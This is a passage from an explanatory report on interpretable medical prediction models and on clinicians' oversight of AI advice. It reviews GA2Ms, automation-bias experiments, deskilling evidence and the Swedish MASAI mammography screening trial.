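- fᵢⱼ gives a further score for a combination of two features, such as age and cancer.

Without the last sum, this is an ordinary generalized additive model (GAM), which statisticians developed in the 1980s. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

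Each feature's curve starts flat. The training algorithm fits a small decision tree, which may use only that feature, to the model's remaining errors and adds the tree to the curve. It does the same for the other features and repeats the process many times, so each curve becomes the sum of many small steps. It then ranks all pairs of features by how well they account for the errors that are left, and adds the best pairs to the model. The pneumonia model had 46 features and used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, for a total of 56 terms.

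Doctors see each curve as a graph, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its score on the vertical. A score above zero raises the predicted risk. For age, the score is about −0.27 up to age 50, reaches zero at about 70 and rises to 0.35 at 86. Pairs of features appear as heat maps. The researchers trained the model on 100 random resamples of the data and drew error bars to show how much each curve varied.

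Microsoft Research later released software for training such models under the name explainable boosting machine. Amsterdam chose one for its welfare fraud model.

Caruana and colleagues trained the pneumonia model on 9,847 patients and tested it on 4,352 others. They also built a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge, using 195,901 patients for training and 100,823 for testing. The table gives the AUC of each method. Random forests and LogitBoost are opaque methods that combine many decision trees.

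| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The GA2M did at least as well as the opaque models, except on readmission, where LogitBoost was negligibly better. According to Caruana, it also matched the best neural networks from the 1990s on the pneumonia data. But all the models performed similarly on this dataset. Caruana and colleagues do not report a GA2M result for the first dataset, where the neural network had led logistic regression by 0.09.

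The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to study one by one, but the software can sort them by how much they contribute to a single patient's predicted risk. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the six largest contributions came from drugs, several of them used in chemotherapy. Together they multiplied the predicted odds of readmission by more than four.

The pneumonia graphs showed the asthma pattern again, along with others that nobody had noticed in the 1990s:

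- **Other illnesses.** Chronic lung disease, a history of chest pain and heart disease also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana suspects the same cause as with asthma, because such patients probably reach care sooner and receive more of it.
- **Missing tests.** Patients had a lower predicted risk if nobody had measured their blood urea nitrogen, a sign of kidney function. Doctors probably do not order this test for patients who look healthy.
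- **Heart rate.** The data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. For 91% of patients the recorded value was 0, which meant that the rate was normal or that nobody had measured it.
- **Age.** Risk jumped at 67 and again at 86, then fell after 100. The first jump might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance. The fall is probably an accident of the data, which included very few patients that old.

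### Removing the asthma term

Suppose, again using invented numbers, that the baseline and all the terms except asthma add up to log-odds of −2.0 for a patient with asthma, a 12% risk of death. The asthma term of −0.4 lowers the total to −2.4, or 8%. If the hospital admits patients whose risk is above 10%, it would send this patient home.

An expert who sees the asthma graph can delete the term, which restores the 12%, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk.

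| Asthma term | Total log-odds | Predicted risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4, as learned | −2.4 | 8% | Send home |
| 0, after deletion | −2.0 | 12% | Admit |
| +0.4, after redrawing | −1.6 | 17% | Admit |

The other terms stay as they were. Every term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one also leaves the average score unchanged.

Caruana advises against removing asthma from the data before training. Other features, such as wheezing or chronic lung disease, are more common in people with asthma, so a model trained without the asthma feature could attribute part of the lower risk to them, which would make the pattern harder to find. If asthma stays in the data, the model can assign the effect to the asthma term, which an expert can then delete.

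The edited model would probably do slightly worse on a test with the hospital's own records, because asthma patients in those records do die less often. A developer who chose between the two versions by accuracy alone would therefore choose the dangerous, unedited one. The expert also has to estimate the right score, because the records cannot show whether it is 0, +0.4 or something higher. Caruana and colleagues did not test the edited model in a clinic, and whether such edits improve admissions is still unknown.

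### Rudin's argument against explaining opaque models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that interpretable models should be the norm wherever a decision can seriously harm someone, because post-hoc explanations of opaque models can be wrong. A post-hoc explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. One that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user does not know which. Even an explanation that reproduces the outputs well may use different features from the model. An interpretable model avoids this problem because its explanation is the calculation itself.

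Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, at least for data with meaningful features such as age or blood pressure. Most people accept opaque models because they expect them to be more accurate. One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. The CORELS algorithm, which looks for the best short list of rules, produced three rules based on age, sex and number of past offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS.

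Rudin also describes her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On any fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Accuracy improved more when the researchers could interpret a model, because they could then find and correct mistakes in the data.

Rudin argues that accurate interpretable models should often exist because many different models usually fit a limited dataset almost equally well. She calls this collection of models a Rashomon set. If it is large and varied, it probably includes at least one simple model. This makes her claim plausible but does not guarantee that such a model exists for a given problem, or that anyone can find it in reasonable time.

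With a simple model, a judge can see when a score ignores the seriousness of the current crime and consider it separately. A short list of inputs also leaves less room for typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake.

Rudin proposes that nobody be allowed to use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. This rule would exclude the neural network on the second pneumonia dataset, because the GA2M performs equally well there. It would not have excluded the neural network on the first dataset in the 1990s, when logistic regression was much less accurate. The pneumonia researchers went further than Rudin's rule required and gave up accuracy to get a model they could read.

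### What a readable model can still hide

A GA2M shows exactly how it calculates a risk, but not why a feature is associated with higher or lower risk. The asthma graph would look the same whether asthma itself protected patients or their doctors' treatment did. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the curves as causes, and they could not say whether the jump in risk at 67 came from retirement, another feature or chance. Readability therefore helps only if someone who knows the field examines and questions the graphs.

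Correlated features make the graphs harder to interpret. Suppose that nearly all asthma patients use an inhaler and hardly anyone else does. A model could give asthma a score of +0.1 and inhaler use −0.5. Most asthma patients would still receive −0.4 in total, but a doctor who looked only at the asthma graph would see a small increase in risk and find nothing wrong. Many other ways of dividing the −0.4 would fit the data almost equally well. Caruana describes a similar problem in GA2Ms, where the algorithm can shift an effect between a feature's own curve and its interactions with other features without changing any prediction.

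Images are harder, because a curve for the brightness of a single pixel would mean nothing to a radiologist. Rudin concedes that interpretability has no clear definition for images, and points to networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images. Such a network might classify a bird as a sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the opaque networks researchers built them from. A user can see which parts the network matched, but the network has learned its own measure of similarity, which an expert might not use.

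People can also misread the graphs. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori, Caruana and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and hid common faults in its data. Six participants had a GAM, and the other five had an opaque model with SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides the credit for a prediction among the features.

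For example, the researchers had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38. This produced a spike in predicted income at that age, but only four of the 11 participants questioned it. One GAM user noticed the spike, could not explain it and concluded that it "makes sense". Three participants noticed that the data included education twice in different forms. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the graphs at 5.6 out of 7.

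In a survey of 197 data scientists, Kaur and colleagues asked what the axes of the graphs meant. Across both tools, only 1.9% accurately described the score on the single-feature graphs, and almost half did not understand it at all. GAM users read the graphs more accurately than SHAP users and found them less tiring. For some participants, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to matter most. These participants had less confidence in the model, but did not rate it as significantly less ready for use.

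The participants were data scientists judging incomes. Doctors might do better with patients, because they know that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia, whereas few people have firm expectations about income at age 38. Still, the study gives a hospital good reason to check that its doctors can read the graphs before it relies on the graphs to find faults.

### The accuracy gap in 2025 and 2026

Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, said that the trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility no longer held for tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as patient records). *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) likewise describes explainable boosting machines as comparable in accuracy to random forests and XGBoost. XGBoost is a popular program for building boosted trees, opaque models that add up many decision trees.

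The largest recent test of a GA2M partly supports them. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) ran a new version on 300 datasets. It ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at predicting categories, with results comparable to leading boosted trees. But this version includes a term for every pair of features. With the 46 pneumonia features, a doctor would have 1,035 pairs to read instead of the 10 that Caruana and colleagues used.

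Dimitriadis and colleagues also tested distribution shift by leaving a region of each dataset out of training and testing on it. On 18 of 22 datasets, the GA2M lost less accuracy than LightGBM, another boosted-tree program. They did not test shifts in which a feature's relationship with the outcome changes, as asthma's would if a hospital began to send asthma patients home.

Meanwhile, opaque models called tabular foundation models have moved ahead of boosted trees. Developers train them in advance on huge numbers of tables, most of them artificial. Given a new table in which some outcomes are known, such a model predicts the rest without further training. In June 2025, LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, was third on the leaderboard in *TabArena* (2025), 37 points behind the leader. By October 2026 it was 547 points behind, according to *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

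These points are Elo ratings, like those in chess. As *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) explains, the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one model beats the other on a dataset. On the usual scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about three times in four. Cheng and colleagues also give ratings for BeyondArena, a broader benchmark with 142 datasets:

| Model | Predicting quantities | Predicting categories |
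|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model | 1,498 | 1,405 |
| CatBoost, the best boosted trees | 1,182 | 1,169 |
| Best linear model | 793 | 949 |

The 41 methods on BeyondArena include no GA2Ms, and only the linear models among them are readable. Boosted trees now trail the leaders, so GA2Ms would too if they perform about as well as boosted trees. Caruana's claim was reasonable when boosted trees were the standard of comparison, but it no longer holds against the best opaque models.

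Elo ratings measure how often a model wins, not by how much. In the 2026 study *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, the foundation model TabPFN averaged 0.854 on 49 datasets, against 0.828 for XGBoost. In a large hospital, a gap of that size could affect many patients.

These benchmarks also measure how well a model predicts recorded outcomes. On the pneumonia data, a foundation model would gain accuracy by learning that asthma patients die less often, and its users would have no graph showing them that pattern. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) identifies this opacity as a central concern when such models replace more transparent ones.

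Rudin's weaker proposal suits this situation better than her proposed ban. It would require anyone who introduces an opaque model for a high-stakes decision to report how accurate an interpretable model is on the same task. A hospital would then know how much accuracy it would give up by choosing a model that its doctors can inspect and edit.

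## Doctors advised by faulty models

The doctors who recognised the asthma rule as dangerous were reading the rules of a model that nobody had yet used on patients. A doctor on a ward usually sees only the model's answer for one patient, yet patients and colleagues rely on her to notice when it is wrong. For *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) ran workshops with staff, patients and students at Geneva University Hospitals. The most critical requirement identified was human review of automated decisions, which 84% of participants supported.

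To test whether doctors can do this, researchers in several experiments gave them advice known to be bad. As remedies, researchers have tried showing doctors an explanation of the model's output and having them record their own diagnosis before they see the model's.

### Heatmaps of a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known test of explanations in JAMA in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states for an online survey. The clinicians read nine vignettes describing real patients with acute respiratory failure, with their symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be a cause.

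The first two vignettes included no model ratings and measured the clinicians' own accuracy, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet. The next six included a model's ratings, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The last included advice from an imaginary colleague. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over.

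The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heatmap of the X-ray with each rating, while the other 231 saw only the rating. The biased models' heatmaps highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low-density bones in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had meant the fault to be obvious and expected clinicians to notice it.

Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without a model. The table shows how much each kind of advice changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

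| Model | Rating only | Rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

A biased model therefore lowered accuracy far more than a standard model raised it. Most of the loss without heatmaps came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that the patient did not have. The heatmaps recovered about 2 points, but this difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Even a gain of 7.2 would have left clinicians about 4 points less accurate than with no model.

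Heatmaps had been more useful to the researchers who audited the COVID-19 models, but those researchers were checking the models for shortcuts, while Jabbour's clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient. The clinicians were also fairly young, with a median age of 34, and were not radiologists, who might understand a heatmap of an X-ray better. But specialists may not gain much either. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap as well, but the gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

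### When an explanation is worth checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain, and accept the answer when checking is not worth it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correct diagnosis is worth 100 units of effort to a doctor, a wrong one is worth nothing, and checking the model's answer always reveals the correct one. If she thinks the model is right 90% of the time, accepting its answer unchecked is worth 90 units on average. Checking is worth 100 units minus the effort it takes, so she gains by checking only if it takes less than 10 units. If she thinks the model is right 60% of the time, she gains by checking if it takes less than 40.

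On this account, an explanation helps only if checking it takes little enough effort. Suppose a doctor believes in the 90% model, and working out the case herself would take 30 units of effort. If checking the explanation takes 5, she should check it. If checking it also takes 30, she will accept the answer unchecked, as she would have without the explanation.

In five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people who saw explanations followed wrong advice as often as people who saw only the answer. In harder mazes, which took more work to solve alone, people who saw explanations followed wrong advice less often. The reduction was larger when the explanations were easier to understand. People also followed wrong advice less often when a correct answer earned them more money.

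This may account for some of the many experiments in which explanations made no difference. In one, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation listed the calories in each ingredient. Checking the list took about as much effort as making the estimate.

The same reasoning fits Jabbour's heatmaps. A route through a maze is easy to check, because it either reaches the exit or runs into a wall. A clinician who notices that the model relied on the patient's bones knows that its reason was bad, but she still has to do as much work as before to find out whether the patient has pneumonia. Jabbour's explanation was different: clinicians have to understand what a heatmap means before they can use it. Her experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, which suggest different remedies. Training might help clinicians who misunderstand heatmaps, but it would not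 make a heatmap more informative about the patient.

### Step-by-step reasoning from a language model

A written argument might be easier to check, since a doctor can compare each step with the image and with what she knows. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. A control group worked without help. The others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, complete with any mistakes it had made:

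- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a differential diagnosis, which lists the five most likely conditions with a short justification for each
- a chain of thought, which sets out step by step how the model reaches one diagnosis

The second column of the table shows how often GPT-4's first choice was right. The last two columns show how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model. Where there is a range, the rate depended on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

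| Format | GPT-4 right | Radiologists' gain over control | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The list of five did worst, although it resembles the way doctors normally reason. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of options looks complete and so leads radiologists to stop considering other conditions.

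Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. The last column supports this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often when the model gave a chain of thought as when it gave a single diagnosis with hardly any explanation. With a chain of thought, they followed correct advice more often, and they received more of it, because GPT-4 got one more case in 20 right when it reasoned step by step.

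The advantage of the chain of thought over the single diagnosis remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. It disappeared when they compared only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, though that comparison left out the cases where the model's advice could make the most difference. Radiologists followed a correct diagnosis just as readily when the chain of thought behind it contained mistakes. If they had been checking the steps closely, those mistakes should have made some of them hesitate.

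The experiment gives good evidence that the format of advice matters, but weaker evidence that explanations help experts catch a model's mistakes. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, including those it advised.

### Deciding before seeing the model's answer

Cognitive forcing designs make people think for themselves, for example by asking them to record their own judgement before they see the model's. They are meant to counter anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise an early experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which these designs made people accept fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. People did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

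In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether deciding first helps doctors when a model breaks down during use. Their 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced doctors. Each participant listened to 40 heartbeat recordings over headphones, with the sound also displayed as a picture, and classified them as normal or abnormal.

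The researchers told participants that an AI system with 96% accuracy in validation would advise them. They then edited its recommendations so that they got steadily worse over four blocks of ten recordings. Half of the recordings in each block were normal.

| Block | Recommendations that were right | Normal sounds called abnormal | Abnormal sounds called normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 0 |
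| 2 | 60% | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 50% | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0% | 5 | 5 |

In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half listened, gave a classification and rated their confidence in it, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Their first answers measure how well they did without the model.

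Across both groups, participants' accuracy with the model fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, while unassisted accuracy held steady. In the first block, assisted participants did worse than the model alone, so accepting all its recommendations would have made them more accurate. In the other three blocks, they did better than the model but worse than unassisted participants. Doctor and model together therefore failed one of the two tests of successful oversight in every block.

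After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, the number rose to 18.

Averaged over all four blocks, people who decided before seeing the model's recommendation were about as accurate as those who saw it first. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, those who decided first were right 52% of the time, against 65% for the other group. There were only two possible answers, so the remaining 48% of their final answers matched the model's, even though they had already written down their own classification.

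The ratings suggest why. Among those who decided first, confidence in their own unassisted answers had dropped by the third block, although these answers were as accurate as before, while trust in the system did not clearly drop until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the advertised accuracy of 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the model. Someone who believes that figure has little reason to put effort into checking. Recording an answer first might add to the self-doubt, because every disagreement then looks like one's own mistake, but the experiment did not test this.

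The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or familiarity with the system may have changed how participants behaved in the last one. Their unassisted accuracy stayed steady, which is some evidence against tiredness and also suggests that the mismatched pictures did not make the sounds harder to classify. The mismatch could still have affected how people used the recommendations. Schlicker and colleagues cannot tell whether the mismatch or the model's total failure produced the results of the last block, including the difference between the groups. That difference is also uncertain because each group had 24 people and scores varied widely. It is safer to conclude that deciding first did not help than that it did harm.

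The setting was artificial in other ways. Participants had no patient to examine and no history beyond age group and sex, and nearly half reported no professional experience. Experience made no difference to the results, though 11 experienced doctors are too few to show whether it matters. A real malfunction might be easier to spot with more information about the patient, or harder if accuracy fell by a few points over several months instead of dropping sharply within 40 cases.

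### AI as a first or second opinion

Another 2026 trial, reported in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had a much more encouraging result. Everett, Bunning and colleagues asked 70 US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, to work through up to six written cases in an hour. Two graders, who did not know where an answer came from, scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

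The doctors used a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. In one group, 27 doctors saw its analysis before giving their own. In the other, 43 doctors first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then entered their answers into the system and received its analysis. The system also compared the two analyses, criticised each diagnosis and invited the doctor to discuss the case.

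Doctors scored 75% with ordinary resources, 85% with AI as a first opinion and 82% with AI as a second opinion. The two orders did not differ statistically significantly overall, but doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of doctors who used it, so the trial provides no evidence that the doctors improved on the model's accuracy.

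The two experiments tested different things. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and their model scored higher than the doctors, so doctors who moved towards its answer usually improved. In the later blocks of Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, moving towards the model's answer usually made participants' answers worse. Everett's doctors also received arguments they could question, while Schlicker's participants received a single word. Discussion might help doctors catch a faulty model, but a trial with a good model can't establish that. Even with the good model, in second-opinion cases, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell 8% of the time after the doctor consulted it and rose 36% of the time.

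Everett and colleagues also found that the model anchored on the doctors' diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when the model went first and in 48% when it had already seen them, despite instructions to disregard them. A doctor who then reads the list may take the agreement as confirmation, when the model has partly repeated her own diagnoses. A hospital can avoid this by having the doctor record her diagnosis where the model cannot see it.

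Neither trial found that deciding first makes doctors more accurate. It can still be useful, because the recorded answers let a hospital compare doctors' accuracy before and after they see the advice. Schlicker and colleagues used this comparison to find that the model was making participants less accurate, although most participants had noticed nothing. The hospital should also count how often doctors reject correct advice. Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite research on second-opinion systems in which this was the more common failure.

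### Training doctors to distrust the model

If doctors follow bad advice because they do not know how language models fail, teaching them should help. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors registered in Pakistan who had already completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

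Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations on three of the six cases. About 70% of doctors in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Doctors given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The doctor's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% of cases with flawed ones.

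These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the errors had no effect on those cases, the loss on the other three was about twice as large, or 28 points on the adjusted figure. The trial shows that a substantial course does not remove automation bias. It cannot show whether the course reduced the bias, because there was no group of untrained doctors. There was also no group without ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether doctors with the flawed recommendations did worse than they would have done alone.

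A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a warning shown to trained doctors at the moment of decision. All 72 participants could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which again contained deliberate errors. Half of them also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers derived these ratings from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw the signals scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

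A traffic light takes almost no effort to read, so this result fits the idea that people check more when checking is easy. But the doctors may have just followed the light, in which case the other models caught the errors, not the doctors. Planted errors are also easier for this method to catch, because the other models were unlikely to make the same ones. Those models might share some of the mistakes ChatGPT makes on its own, and the light would then be green for a wrong answer.

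### Whether overseers keep their skill

These experiments lasted a few hours at most. Over months, doctors who work with a model may get less practice at the task they are supposed to check, and so lose skill at it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this loss among doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. AI systems mark possible polyps on the screen during the examination.

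The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). The Norwegian trial *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that a higher rate lowers patients' later risk of bowel cancer and of death.

Four Polish centres introduced AI into routine practice but continued to do some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared the examinations without AI in the three months before the introduction with those in the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the counts for the 19 experienced endoscopists in the study:

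| Examinations without AI | Number | With an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |

The drop of 6 percentage points has a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Adenomas are more common in men and in people over 60, so a change in the mix of patients could produce such a drop. In an analysis that included sex and age, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after AI was introduced, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills*.

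Because the study was observational, other explanations remain. Nobody assigned patients at random to the two periods or, in the second period, to examinations with or without AI. If doctors tended to use AI for patients who seemed more likely to have polyps, the patients examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find, and sex and age would account for only part of that difference. Detection may also vary with the season or have been falling already, and three months before and after is too short a time to tell. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

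Other evidence is limited and mixed. The review found no other study that directly measured loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's findings "a reassuring signal" that endoscopists can learn from working with AI. Both effects are plausible, since a system that marks flat, easily missed polyps may teach doctors what to look for but may also lead them to rely on its marks.

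If the loss is real, a hospital could overlook it while the AI works, because the system may find the polyps that the doctor no longer notices. The loss would matter when the system fails and patients depend on the doctor alone. It would also make oversight look better than it is. A hospital that first measured its endoscopists' unaided detection rate after introducing the AI would record 22% instead of 28%, and could then count 25% with AI as an improvement.

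## Radiologists and AI in breast cancer screening

Most women who attend breast cancer screening have no symptoms. Radiologists check their mammograms (breast X-rays) and recall women for further tests if something looks suspicious. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In one experiment, wrong suggestions that seemed to come from an AI system sharply lowered radiologists' accuracy, regardless of their experience. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists supported by AI found more cancers than those without it and did slightly more than half as much reading.

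### Wrong suggestions in an experiment

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a purported AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. The suggested category was correct for all of the first ten mammograms, which served as training, but wrong for 12 of the other 40.

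| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiology society whose journal published the experiment. They still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

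The suggestions were right for 28 of the 40 mammograms, or 70%. If the table's figures apply to those 40, inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time, moderately experienced ones 64% and very experienced ones 71%. Most of the radiologists would have done better by accepting every suggestion. They misread most of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions and rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions.

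The experiment had no condition without AI, as the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging points out, so it is unclear how many of the 12 misleading cases the radiologists would have got right by themselves. A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, included that comparison. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some of the scans, the AI wrongly marked harmless features as aneurysms (bulges in an artery). Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with it. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

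AI can also mislead radiologists by failing to mark a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. They also looked at those cases less closely, which suggests that they searched less because the AI had found nothing.

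Experience helped in two of these experiments, but older research gives less reason to rely on it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites a study by Povyakalo and colleagues of earlier software that marked suspicious areas. The software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancer from harmless findings, and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six who were best.

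Dratsch told RSNA that hospitals could show radiologists the system's confidence level, teach them how it reaches its results and make them feel accountable for their decisions. These measures are meant to improve how radiologists respond to the system's advice. The Swedish trial also changed which mammograms got a second reader.

### How the Swedish trial divided the reading

The trial's name, MASAI, stands for Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how software randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported reading or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, reading took four steps:

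1. Transpara, a commercial AI system, gave each woman's mammograms a risk score from 1 to 10. Its developers had calibrated it so that about a tenth of examinations received each score.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The second could see the first one's assessment, as is normal in the region.
3. Radiologists saw the risk score from the start but first read the images without marks. If the score was 8, 9 or 10, they then switched on the AI's marks for suspicious areas.
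4. They cleared the woman, recalled her or referred her case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together. For the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, their instructions were to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The software failed to process 342 examinations, which radiologists read in the standard way. At least one radiologist read each mammogram, so the AI never cleared a woman by itself.

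The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read. This makes it unlikely that the AI group simply had better radiologists. In the trial's interim safety report, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues write that only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

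Dropping the second reading for nine women in ten risked missing cancers. Lång and colleagues cite an analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. They also cite earlier studies in which the same version of the AI gave 87–90% of screen-detected cancers a score of 10, so most such cancers would still get two readers.

The researchers checked safety after the first 80,033 women. They had set a minimum of 3 detected cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, and the rate was 6.1, so the trial continued.

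### More cancers found with less reading

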